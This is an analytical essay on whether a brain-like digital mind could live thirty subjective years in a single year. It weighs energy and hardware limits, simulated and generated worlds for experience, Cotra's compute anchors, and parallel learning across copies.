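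A brain that runs on 20 watts and has 10^14 synaptic events a second uses 200 fJ per event. At Landauer's limit, that much energy could erase about 70 million bits. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel says the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near the limit. He gives the example of biological systems that use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

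Sending a signal takes energy too. A wire stores electric charge, and a conventional chip loses this energy when it changes the wire's voltage:

*energy = ½ × C × V²*

C is the wire's capacitance, or how much charge it holds per volt, and V is the voltage. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* estimates a capacitance of about 1.3 × 10^-13 farads per millimetre. At one volt, a signal therefore uses about 65 fJ per millimetre, close to Cannell's figure.

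The same formula applies to a nerve. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) considers insulated nerve fibres, where a spike jumps between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart. Each jump charges and discharges about 9 × 10^-13 farads at 0.11 volts, which takes 5 fJ. The fibre holds about seven times as much charge per volt as the chip's wire, but operates at a ninth of the voltage. Because the formula squares the voltage, the nerve uses about a thirteenth of the energy.

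Merkle used this to estimate the most computing the brain could do. If the brain uses 10 watts for signalling, its spikes can travel a combined total of at most 2 × 10^15 millimetres a second. He guessed that a spike passes about one synapse per millimetre, which gives at most 2 × 10^15 synaptic events a second. The reference case, at human speed, assumes a twentieth of that.

Clock speed affects energy through the same formula. A transistor uses energy in proportion to the square of its voltage each time it switches, and a faster clock needs a higher voltage. A common approximation is:

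*maximum clock speed ∝ (V − V₀)² ÷ V*

V₀ is the voltage at which the transistor starts to turn on. If V₀ is 0.5 volts, lowering the supply from 1 volt to 0.7 cuts the maximum speed to 23 percent and the energy per operation to 49 percent of their original values. Four to five of these slower chips could do the work of one fast chip on about half the power. The saving is smaller in practice because transistors leak current even when idle, and using more chips increases the total leakage.

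In SpiNNaker2, according to Mayr and colleagues, a core with few incoming spikes can save power by spreading its work over the available millisecond and running at a lower voltage. At thirty times human speed, the same work would have to fit into 33 microseconds, so the machine would need more cores to keep the voltage low.

### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Cannell argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency possible for a conventional computer of its size. He excludes exotic designs, such as computers that avoid erasing information. If he is right, better conventional hardware could approach the brain's power consumption but not fall far below it.

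He starts from Landauer's limit, but a bit with that little energy would be too unreliable. He estimates that a reliable bit takes about 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, some fifty times more. He then treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use this much energy to pass the bit on. Moving a bit one millimetre therefore takes about 100 fJ, close to what real chips use. The brain has roughly a billion metres of wiring, so sending 10 bits a second along all of it would take about 1 watt.

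Cannell also estimates that the brain's synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt in total. He compares a synaptic event to an analogue multiplication of two 8-bit numbers, which needs about 100,000 charged particles to be precise enough. The minimum for synapses and wiring together is within about a factor of ten of the 10 watts he allows for the brain.

Cannell's critics mostly disputed his claims about the energy used by wires. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil points out that moving a bit does not erase it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. The post also argues that a computer could recover most of the energy that represents a reliable bit, and that the minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is thousands of times lower than for Cannell's analogue one. Cannell replied that conventional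 chips lose all the energy that represents a bit, and that a real digital multiplier also uses energy in its wiring.

Byrnes rejected the picture of tiles because the voltage on a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises almost everywhere at once, so there is no row of separate bits to copy. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which quotes him, also reproduces a counterexample from the commenter spxtr. A thick coaxial cable 100 metres long loses 0.906 watts when 1 watt of signal enters it, and in theory it can carry 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of the 10 fJ that Cannell gives as a lower bound.

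This shows that the 10 fJ figure is not a law of physics, but it does not show that chips can do much better, because nobody could wire a chip with thick cable. Cannell's best reply is that his tile model predicts the capacitance of a small wire almost exactly, which he considers too close to be a coincidence. Another commenter's simpler explanation is that capacitance per millimetre depends mainly on the ratio of a wire's thickness to that of its insulation, and most wires have similar ratios.

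The contest's organiser had once given a talk on Cannell's view, but after the contest he was much more sceptical and judged the tile model likely invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. This seems fair. Conventional chips spend much of their energy sending signals through wires, and keeping memory close to computation reduces that energy, but neither fact shows that the brain is near a fundamental limit.

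Even if Cannell were right, his limit would hardly matter for a lifetime in a year. He calculates that hardware as efficient as a brain would draw about 10 kilowatts at a thousand times the brain's speed and 10 megawatts at a million times, so it would draw 300 watts at thirty times. He also argues that a much faster machine the size of a brain would overheat, but a brain-sized machine drawing 300 watts would give off about 30 kilowatts per square metre, a small fraction of what a GPU does. Commenters on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* dispute his cooling formula, but a data centre can avoid overheating by spreading the machine out.

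Efficiency may not matter much. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compares brains to birds, which fly very far per calorie. Aeroplanes use more energy but fly much faster, which is practical because fuel is cheap. Another participant argues in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* that no wider conclusion depends on the dispute over wires. Even a machine a thousand times less efficient than a brain would draw only 600 kilowatts to live a lifetime in a year, less than the GPUs that hold the synapses.

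### How much better could chips get?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group describes as a rough note, estimates how many more operations per joule hardware could perform. The note uses Epoch AI's estimate that present chip technology could improve 200-fold. Epoch AI has measured improvement of 40 percent a year, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years.

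Forethought estimates how far hardware could improve beyond present technology using Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At that limit, one joule can erase 3 × 10^20 bits. An operation on 8-bit numbers turns two numbers into one, so it erases at least eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Today's chips reach about 10^13, so they could improve up to three-million-fold. Ten erasures is optimistic, because an ordinary multiplier discards many intermediate results. If it erased a thousand bits per operation, the possible improvement would be 30,000-fold.

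By this measure, the brain is also far from the limit. The reference case's 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts is 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, or about 1/600,000 of Forethought's ceiling. That gap is close to Yudkowsky's estimate of about six orders of magnitude. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* quotes Cannell's criticism of that estimate.

The table applies these improvements to the power estimates for a lifetime in a year.

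| Estimate | On present chips | 200 times more efficient | 3 million times more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only, in practice | 100 kW | 500 W | 0.03 W |
| Enough GPUs to hold the synapses | 1 to 2 MW | 5 to 10 kW | 0.3 to 0.7 W |
| A few thousand to 30,000 H100s | 4 to 42 MW | 20 to 210 kW | 1 to 14 W |

A 200-fold gain in efficiency would bring the power used for arithmetic below the 600 watts that hardware as efficient as a brain would draw. The lower two rows apply only if memory and wiring improve as much as arithmetic, which they have not done so far. Fetching synapses from memory three centimetres away would still take 72 kilowatts, however efficient the arithmetic became. With memory one millimetre away, it would take 2.4 kilowatts. A few kilowatts is therefore a more realistic goal for conventional chips than 500 watts, and reaching it would require putting memory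 beside computation as well as improving the transistors.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run each step backwards, so in principle it could also recover most of the energy it puts into its signals. Forethought notes that this could raise the ceiling further.

One way to recover the energy is to change voltages gradually, so that less of it turns into heat, but this slows the circuit down. In the ideal case, a circuit that switches a thousand times more slowly loses a thousandth as much energy per operation. Doing the same work in the same time would then take a thousand times as many circuits.

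A brain-like mind could run on slow circuits better than most programs could, because it does so much in parallel. At thirty times human speed, a neural step of 10 milliseconds lasts 333 microseconds, which is long enough for a reversible chip with a clock of only one megahertz to perform 333 operations in a row. At a million times human speed, the step would last 10 nanoseconds, which is too short for the chip to complete one operation.

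It is doubtful that anyone can build such a machine. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 23, 2020* (2020), Wolpert said that statistical physicists regard logically reversible computation as a non-starter, and argued that it would not save energy. Cannell is less dismissive, but wrote in the comments on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that almost nobody was working on it. The estimates for a lifetime in a year do not depend on reversible computing, because conventional chips are still far from Landauer's limit.

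### What does extra speed cost?

Hanson expects the cost of an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, but only the computing works this way. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains his reasoning with two emulations, Anna and Ben. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power. She needs about the same amount of memory, because her brain has as much in it as his. The cost per year is therefore:

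*cost = memory + speed × computing at human speed*

Dividing by speed gives the cost of each subjective year:

*cost per subjective year = memory ÷ speed + computing at human speed*

Slowing an emulation down saves money as long as computing costs more than memory. Once memory makes up most of the cost, halving the speed saves almost nothing per wall-clock year and nearly doubles the cost of each subjective year. Grace reports that Hanson used this tradeoff to estimate how slowly the slowest emulations would run. His middle estimate was a ten-billionth of human speed. At that speed, a mind would experience about a year over the age of the universe.

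In the reference case on Rubin GPUs, memory remains the main cost up to 67 times human speed, the fastest their bandwidth allows. Hanson's estimate is much lower, probably because an emulation that runs extremely slowly could stay on cheap, slow storage such as a hard disk, while one that thinks at human speed or faster needs memory its chips can read many times a second.

Above 67 times human speed, the mind would need more GPUs, so its power use would start to rise with its speed. It would rise more than proportionally if engineers also had to raise the chips' voltage or use faster links between them.

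## Where would thirty years of experience come from in one year?

A mind that runs thirty times faster than a person needs surroundings that keep up, or it will spend most of its life waiting. If someone takes ten seconds to reply, the mind waits five subjective minutes. It hears ordinary speech at one word every twelve subjective seconds. It could slow down to human speed for the conversation, which would spare it the boredom but use up just as much of the year.

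Suppose that a share *p* of a lifetime has to happen at the world's pace, and that the mind slows down to match. If the lifetime is L years long, this part takes pL years. The remaining (1 − p)L years go faster by the speed-up factor s, so the total is:

*T = pL + (1 − p)L/s*

Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors speed up a program when part of it must run in sequence. The table applies the law to a lifetime of thirty years.

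| Share at the world's pace | Time per subjective day | Total at a factor of 30 | Factor needed to finish in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 1 year | 30 |
| 1% | 14 minutes | 1.3 years | 42 |
| 2% | 29 minutes | 1.6 years | 74 |
| 3% | 43 minutes | 1.9 years | 290 |
| 10% | 2.4 hours | 3.9 years | impossible |

If a digital mind spends 10 percent of its thirty years at human speed, that part alone takes three years, however fast its chips are. To finish within one year, it can spend at most a thirtieth of its life at human speed, or 48 minutes of each subjective day. An hour of ordinary conversation per subjective day would take 1.25 years over the thirty years.

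The mind could save some time by doing other things while it waits. If it filled every gap, the two parts would overlap, and the total would be whichever is larger, pL or L/s. Waiting would then add no time if p were a thirtieth or less, but at 10 percent the lifetime would still take three years. People can't read between the words of a conversation, but the mind might be able to, because it would experience twelve seconds between words.

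### Text and recordings

Text is the easiest source of experience to speed up. A digital mind reading at thirty times a person's speed, or about 120 words a second, would finish a 90,000-word novel in twelve and a half minutes. A year of nonstop reading would come to 3.8 billion words, or about 23 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

Children hear far fewer words than that. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay critical of language models, puts the total by age four at 105 million, assuming a child hears 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day. It calls this estimate ludicrously high and suggests the true figure is ten to a hundred times lower. Even at the high rate, a person would hear fewer than 800 million words in thirty years.

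Recorded sound and video are nearly as easy. To a mind running thirty times faster than a person, a recording played at thirty times its usual speed would seem normal. Sixteen waking hours a day for thirty years comes to 175,000 hours of video. At a typical streaming rate of 5 million bits a second, they would take up about 400 terabytes. Plenty of video exists. An earlier Minecraft-playing program from OpenAI learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos of that one game.

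But a recording can't respond to what the learner does. A child who drops a spoon sees what happens to it and how a parent reacts, while a video shows only the results of other people's choices. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) uses this difference to define a simulator, which must accept an action at any moment, update the world and send back the new view.

### Simulated and generated worlds

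A physics simulator is a program that calculates how objects move from rules that people have written. It can run at any speed the computer can handle. Minecraft, for example, updates its world 20 times a second, so running it thirty times faster would take 600 updates a second, or one every 1.7 milliseconds. A computer can do this if not too much is happening at once. Cloth, water and crowds take much more computing than rigid blocks. Making such a world rich enough to grow up in is harder, because somebody has to build every object and nobody knows how to write rules that make a simulated person behave like a real one.

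World models avoid some of this work. These are AI systems that learn from video to predict what a viewer will see next, often taking the viewer's actions into account. Most of the interactive ones aim to run in real time, because they are meant for people to play in. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 runs at 24 frames a second, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, the summary of a conference talk.

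Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *RAR*, give a simple formula for how fast a generated world runs:

*speed relative to real time = frames generated per second ÷ frames needed per second of action*

By this measure, most world models barely keep up with real time. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which generates Minecraft slightly faster than the real game runs. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes a model of a different game that takes about 70 milliseconds to produce two frames. The fastest model in the table comes from *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It generates four frames at a time, and the model it builds on shows about 16 frames for each second of action.

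| World model | Hardware | Frames generated per second | Frames per second of action | Times faster than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | One H100 | 21 | 20 | 1.05 |
| Multiplayer game model | One B200 | 29 | 20 | 1.4 |
| Lucid-v1 (Minecraft) | One H100 | 44 | 20 | 2.2 |
| FastFrames, small version | One B200 | 111 | 16 | 7 |
| FastFrames, small version | Eight B200s | 286 | 16 | 18 |

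A factor of thirty is therefore close, at least for video at modest resolution. Better software has already brought larger gains. Hafner and colleagues started with a standard design that generated 0.8 frames a second and made it about 27 times faster on the same chip.

However, the FastFrames speeds are for video that follows a written description and doesn't respond to the viewer's actions. When Chou and colleagues applied their methods to two models that respond to camera movements or physical forces, each step took just over 50 milliseconds on eight chips, compared with 14 for FastFrames, although each step also covered more frames. Eight B200 chips ran FastFrames only 2.6 times faster than one, because the chips have to exchange results at every layer of the network.

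The delay before the world responds is a separate problem. Chou and colleagues cite studies in which people noticed delays of about 50 to 60 milliseconds. A mind running thirty times faster would notice delays of about 2 milliseconds. The best FastFrames time, 14 milliseconds, would feel to it like four-tenths of a second, so it would notice a lag with every movement.

A world model can also run faster by generating fewer frames. Liu, Yan and colleagues trained theirs to take time steps of different lengths, so it could generate the game *Doom* at 14 to 70 frames per second of game time. On the same hardware, the world would run five times faster at the lowest rate than at the highest. But at lower rates, quick events, such as a ball reaching a hand, may fall between frames.

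### A world that lasts longer than two minutes

For someone growing up, it matters more that the world stays the same from one day to the next. Dreamer 4 can take into account only the last 9.6 seconds. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor to Genie 3 with sound and more natural human movement. The new model keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to The Indian Express's *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*.

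A mind running at thirty times human speed would finish those two minutes in four seconds. Filling the waking hours of a thirty-year life would take more than five million such scenes. The mind could learn a lot about how water splashes, but it could not return to the same kitchen every morning or find out whether a friend keeps a promise. Even within a scene, details drift and objects change abruptly or vanish, as TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* points out.

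One solution is to use a separate program to keep track of the world. In *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026), a conventional game program supplies a crude version of each scene, with flat-coloured blocks for buildings and a box for the player. An AI model turns this into realistic video, and the buildings, trees and vehicles stay where the game program put them. The system runs on one consumer GPU. Its test runs lasted only 40 seconds, but a game program could in principle store a town for thirty years, leaving the AI model only to draw it. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page describes a looser division of labour, in which language models do some of the reasoning that keeps the simulation coherent.

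### What would it cost to feed the senses?

Zheng and Meister estimate that human senses gather about a billion bits a second, which gives a rough idea of how much data a full life would need. At thirty times human speed, a digital mind would need 30 billion bits, or 3.75 gigabytes, a second. Delivering that would be easy, since the reference case already reads nearly a million times as much from its synapses.

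Producing the data takes more work. On one B200, FastFrames generates about 1.1 billion bits of uncompressed video a second, so generating 30 billion bits a second would take about 28 chips if the work divided perfectly among them. At the lower efficiency of the eight-chip version, it would take about 88. If each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, and rents for $20,000 a year, generating the video would take roughly 60 to 180 kilowatts and cost $0.6 to $1.8 million for the year. That is much less power than the one to two megawatts needed just to hold the mind's synapses.

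This comparison is rough, because bits of video are not equivalent to bits from the senses. Neighbouring pixels are often almost identical, and the video includes nothing for touch, smell or balance. A mind trained from scratch might need much less, because it would not have to look at pictures. The agent in Dreamer 4 learns directly from the world model's compressed description of each scene, and Hafner and colleagues turned these descriptions into images only so that people could see them. A copied brain, though, would need the signals its eyes and ears used to send.

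### Robots and company

Real bodies are much harder to speed up. To make the same movement in a thirtieth of the time, a robot arm has to move 30 times as fast and accelerate 900 times as hard. Most robots, and most of the things they pick up, would break. Gravity also stays the same, so a robot learning to walk or juggle still has to wait for things to fall.

Byrnes considers the possibility that a mind could learn only by controlling a real robot, handling objects and talking to people, for tens of thousands of hours, one after another. He thinks this is highly unlikely, but it would rule out living a lifetime in a year, because even ten thousand hours is 1.14 years of continuous operation. Many robots could practise at once, but that would help only if one mind could absorb what they all learned.

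Conversation with people has the same limit, but conversation with other digital minds does not. Language models can already write fast enough. Speech at thirty times human speed requires about 100 tokens a second, at the usual three-quarters of a word per token, and the quickest service generates up to 750. The models would also have to reply promptly. People usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns, which becomes 7 milliseconds at thirty times human speed. If a model took half a second to start its answer, the pause would seem like fifteen seconds to a mind running at that speed.

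Other digital minds would be useful company only if they all ran at a similar speed. Grace explains that in Hanson's imagined society, some emulations would live whole lifetimes while others were starting a single thought. A parent and a friend like the mind in the reference case would each need their own hardware, so power use would triple. The first mind of its kind would also have no adults like itself to learn from. It would have to be raised by language models, by copied people if any existed, or by humans for less than 48 minutes a day.

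### Does a mind need a body?

Byrnes expects future programmers to rely mostly on YouTube videos, books and virtual environments, which are easy to speed up, and to add comparatively little real-world practice at the very end. He points out that people used to the real world soon learn to get around in virtual reality, and he expects the reverse to work too. The reverse may be harder, though. Someone who puts on a headset keeps the same eyes, hands and sense of balance, and the virtual world was designed to suit them. A mind that had known only virtual worlds might have to adjust to real weight and friction if its simulator had modelled them inaccurately.

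Dreamer 4 provides better evidence for his view. Hafner and colleagues trained its world model on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video, but gave some versions the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only part of it. They then used two measures of image quality to test how accurately each version predicted the results of actions. On each measure, they set the score of a model trained without actions at 0 percent and the score of one trained with all of them at 100 percent. With 100 hours of actions, the model scored 85 percent on one measure and 100 percent on the other. With 10 hours, it scored 53 and 75 percent.

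The model could also apply what it had learned about actions to places it had seen only on video. Hafner and colleagues gave it actions from Minecraft's ordinary landscape but only video from the game's two other dimensions, which look completely different. It scored 76 and 80 percent there.

In this experiment, watching supplied most of the knowledge, and a little practice connected it to actions. If a digital mind needed the same share of real practice as the 100-hour version, about 4 percent, thirty years of experience would take 2.1 years at a factor of 30. With the 10-hour version's share, it would take 1.1 years. But predicting the next few frames of a blocky video game is a much smaller task than learning what a person learns in thirty years.

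Those who think bodies matter can reply that children don't only learn what follows from an action, but also choose what to try and have to live with the results. They get hungry and hurt themselves, and other people praise them, blame them and depend on them. It is hard to see how anyone could learn to be trustworthy from videos. This argument shows that a mind needs a body and company that respond to it, but it doesn't show that they have to be made of flesh. The main question is whether a simulated body and simulated people would be good enough, and nobody has tried to raise a mind that way.

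A copied brain needs some kind of body from the start, because it already expects one. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the program has to translate brain activity into speech and movement, and turn light, sound and chemical signals such as hormones into input the simulated brain can use. Experts disagree about whether an emulation needs the whole body and nervous system, or just the brain, or even part of it. Simulations of a small worm already combine its nervous system, body and surroundings and reproduce some of its basic behaviour. Nobody has done this for a whole mammal, and Zanichelli and colleagues write that connecting brain models to interactive environments is not yet standard practice.

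A fast emulation would need a simulated body too. If a brain running at thirty times normal speed controlled a robot body, a half-second arm movement would take fifteen subjective seconds. A simulated body could keep up if everything in it ran at the same speed as the brain, including digestion, hormones and a 48-minute cycle of day and night.

### Do simulated skills work in the real world?

Byrnes's plan also depends on skills carrying over from simulation to reality. Dreamer 4 is a useful test because its agent practised only inside the world model, never in the real game. Hafner and colleagues then let it play 1,000 hour-long games of real Minecraft. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 percent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, but found a diamond in only 0.7 percent. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or around 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find one.

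These results are impressive for an agent that learned from recordings, and it did better with practice in the world model than with imitation alone. The simpler skills carried over well, but success fell sharply as tasks required more steps. Errors in the world model may be part of the reason. If each imagined second had a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, a 20-minute task would be free of errors only about 30 percent of the time.

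The quality of the simulation matters as much as its speed. When people tried sixteen tasks inside several Minecraft world models, they completed 14 in Dreamer 4, five in a large model called Oasis and none in Lucid-v1, the fastest of the three. In Oasis, large structures soon appeared after a player placed a few blocks, so an agent trained there would learn that it doesn't need to finish a wall. According to TechRadar, a learner can become very good at solving problems that don't exist outside the simulation.

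Robot researchers deal with this partly by changing the simulator's friction, weights and lighting at random from one practice run to the next, so that the robot learns movements that work under many conditions. They also keep drawing on real experience. *AcceRL* (2026) describes a system that trains robot controllers by first collecting real attempts at a task, then using them as starting points for imagined ones. The system limits the imagined attempts to a fixed length so that errors have less time to build up.

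*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains why one round of real data may not be enough. As a robot controller improves, it gets into situations that weren't in the world model's training data, where a fixed simulator fails most often. A method called World-VLA-Loop therefore updates the world model with data from the improved controller's attempts, then trains the controller again.

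Leaving real practice until the very end would be a problem for a mind that is growing up. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) argues that an agent needs the real environment only to build and strengthen its world model, which is probably right for a game whose rules never change. But a growing mind keeps reaching new situations, so its simulator would need correcting throughout its childhood and perhaps long after.

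Regular checks against reality could still fit into the year if they were short. A mind that spent half an hour of every subjective day with a real robot would use about seven and a half months of the year. It would have to live the rest of its thirty years in the remaining four and a half months, at about 78 times human speed.

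## Would faster or parallel experience produce an adult's abilities?

A year of fast hardware and well-chosen experience would produce an adult's abilities only if the program learned about as well as a child does. Cotra considered this possibility in her 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Under her "lifetime anchor", training such an AI would take about as much computation as a brain performs between birth and adulthood. In the reference case, that is 10^24 FLOP. Byrnes reports her estimate that this much computation would have cost about $10 million in 2019.

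Cotra did not expect 10^24 FLOP to be enough, so she multiplied it by an inefficiency factor centred on 1,000, which gave a median of 10^27. She then excluded amounts of computation that companies had already tried without success, which raised the median to 10^28. Even then, she gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent.

The table compares it with her other estimates. Three extrapolate from how much data existing AI models need. They differ in their horizon, which is how long the learner has to act before it finds out how well it did. The last column shows how long each would take on hardware that performs 10^24 FLOP a year, the rate the reference case requires.

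| Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight | Years on the reference case's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 10,000 |
| AI trends, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 10 million |
| Information in the human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 billion |
| AI trends, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 30 billion |
| AI trends, horizon of about a year | 10^38 | 15% | 100 trillion |
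| All animal brains over evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 100 quadrillion |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that even 10^41 FLOP would be too little. Her 2020 figures imply that a learner starting from nothing would almost certainly not develop an adult's abilities in a year on the hardware described so far.

### Cotra's reasons and Byrnes's replies

Cotra's factor of 1,000 is based partly on how much data AI models use. OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, which she equates with about a hundred lifetimes of reading, but it was far from transforming the economy. Babies also start with help from evolution, such as a readiness to recognise faces and to expect objects to have edges, so a program might need extra computation to catch up. She also cites Christiano's finding that making an artefact tends to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy as growing its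 natural counterpart.

She had two further reasons for the low weight. First, 10^24 FLOP or a little more would be enough only if the model were far smaller than a brain, at perhaps 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP/s, or if it were brain-sized and learned from far less data than the trends suggest. She thought both unlikely. Second, if so little computation could transform the economy, some company would probably have paid for it already.

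Byrnes answers by assuming, for the sake of argument, that the brain's learning method is fundamentally different from that of today's neural networks, that people could understand it, and that nobody has found it yet. Trends in existing models would then be weak evidence of how much data a brain-like program needs, and companies could not have bought an algorithm that did not exist. He rejects the comparison with artefacts as double counting.

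These replies are consistent, but they mean that living a lifetime in a year depends on a discovery. Byrnes guesses that once somebody makes it, engineers would need three to six years to turn rough research code into something that runs well at large scale. He also expects one or two full-length training runs to be enough, because researchers could settle most of the design in smaller experiments and might be able to rescue a run that went wrong. Each full run lasts a year, so if a serious mistake came to light at a subjective age of twenty and nothing could be saved, eight months of training would be lost.

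### What happened when companies passed 10^24 FLOP

Companies have since trained many models with much more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime. In a 2025 survey, Epoch AI identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train.

| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Lifetimes of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 |
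| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 |

Some of these figures are rough because Epoch AI often inferred the computation from test scores when a company published too little information. Those estimates are off by a factor of about 2.2 on average. In Epoch AI's data, Grok-3 was the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and if the trend continues, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

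A lifetime's worth of computation does not by itself produce an adult's abilities, because the method also matters. GPT-4 used 21 lifetimes' worth and scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, according to the University of Rochester's *How artificial general intelligence could learn like a human*, but it could not go on to learn a profession as a law graduate does. More data does not always help much either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some people suspected that it lacked its rivals' improved methods.

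Those improvements also complicate the test of Cotra's forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective published in February 2026, compares her assumptions with Epoch AI's later data. She had expected better algorithms to make each FLOP about 1.3 times as useful every year, but they made it about 3 times as useful. Tripling every year for five years gives a factor of 243, so Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would have been equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020, ten times her median for the lifetime anchor.

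The 5 percent was too low if models of that size are close to transforming the economy, and too high if they are missing something essential. Neither conclusion applies to Byrnes's version, because all these models use the kind of learning that he thinks is different from the brain's. The retrospective finds that no shift to a new paradigm had occurred by early 2026, so the algorithm he thinks is missing had still not been found.

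### Many short lives instead of one long one

Language models already get through thousands of years' worth of text in months, because many copies learn at once. A training program puts identical copies of the model on many groups of chips and gives each copy different text. Each copy works out a gradient, which is a list of how every connection strength should change to reduce the model's errors. The program averages the gradients, makes the same change to every copy, and repeats the process:

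*new strengths = old strengths − step size × average gradient*

The examples that go into one average make up a batch. A gradient from a single example is a noisy guide to what would help in general, and averaging reduces the noise by the square root of the batch size. Four times as many copies therefore halve it. Once the noise is small, extra copies barely change the average, and the model can improve only by taking another step. A common approximation is:

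*steps needed = fewest possible steps × (1 + critical batch ÷ batch)*

*examples needed = fewest possible examples × (1 + batch ÷ critical batch)*

The critical batch is the size at which both quantities are twice their minimum.

| Batch, relative to the critical batch | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
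| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Increasing the batch from the critical size to a hundred times that size cuts the number of steps by almost half but requires about fifty times as much experience. The remaining steps have to happen one after another, so adding more copies can't remove them.

Game-playing programs used this method on a huge scale in the late 2010s. OpenAI reported in 2018 that OpenAI Five, its program for the team game *Dota 2*, was playing about 180 years of games against itself every day. DeepMind did not publish such a figure for AlphaStar, but a critic of Byrnes derived one in a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. Twelve groups of learners each took in about 25,000 new moments of play a second for 44 days, and each moment covered 0.369 seconds of a game. That comes to 13,300 years, or about 300 years a day. (Cotra's count for AlphaStar is more than twenty times higher, at 10,000 lifetimes,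 so such totals depend heavily on what people choose to count.)

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level at *StarCraft II*, but it had first studied 971,000 human games, about 18 years of play. A person can become competitive in well under a year. Parallel play gave AlphaStar in 44 days what takes a person months, but it required more than ten thousand times as much experience, and AlphaStar learned only the game. Byrnes estimated that AlphaStar's hardware could get through a lifetime in 140 days, but he assumed that its training took 14 days, not 44. If the total of 10^23 FLOP is right, a lifetime would take 440 days.

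### Could a mind merge what its copies learned?

Byrnes originally assumed that a brain-like learner would have to live its thirty years in order. After a reader objected, he proposed a thought experiment in which ten copies of a program resembling an eight-year-old's brain each spend an hour on a different activity, such as reading a book about trucks, watching a baking show, or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. He asked whether all ten hours of learning could then be combined in one mind, as if it had done the ten things in turn.

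An AI engineer would probably say that parallel experience would work, since AI training already uses it. Byrnes imagined a biologist who would disagree because brains never evolved to learn that way. A reader replied that animals cannot split and merge, so they provide no evidence about whether their way of learning would work if they could. More experience is generally better than less. For example, someone facing a deadly maze would be glad to watch other people try it first.

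I find the reader's point about animals convincing, but it doesn't show how much time merging would save. Averaging works for language models because the copies start each step with identical connections. If ten copies learned separately for a year, each might store the same lesson in different synapses, and averaging them could degrade what all ten had learned. Some lessons also depend on earlier ones. Byrnes's example is that people learn multiplication before exponentiation, and exponentiation long before advanced algebra. He is cautiously optimistic that frequent merging would help, but does not know whether it could cut thirty serial years to fifteen, five or two.

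The answer affects how much hardware a lifetime in a year would need. If only two years of experience had to happen in order, and copies could have the rest in parallel, a speed-up factor of two would be enough. For the kind of network Cannell has in mind, which reads every synapse at every step, reading the synapses would then take about 6,000 H100s instead of 90,000, although the machine would still have to do the copies' arithmetic.

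Cannell expects parallel experience to work nearly as well as speed. He suggests that a thousand copies running at human speed could live the equivalent of a human lifetime in about a month. Together they would live thirty years in eleven days, so a month leaves some room for waste. At his estimate of one megawatt for all the copies, they would use about 730 megawatt-hours in a month, which would cost $73,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

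But his copies have to share one set of synapses, so none of them could permanently learn anything by itself between updates. Each would have to keep its recent memories separately, as a language model does with the text of a conversation, until the program merged them into the shared synapses.

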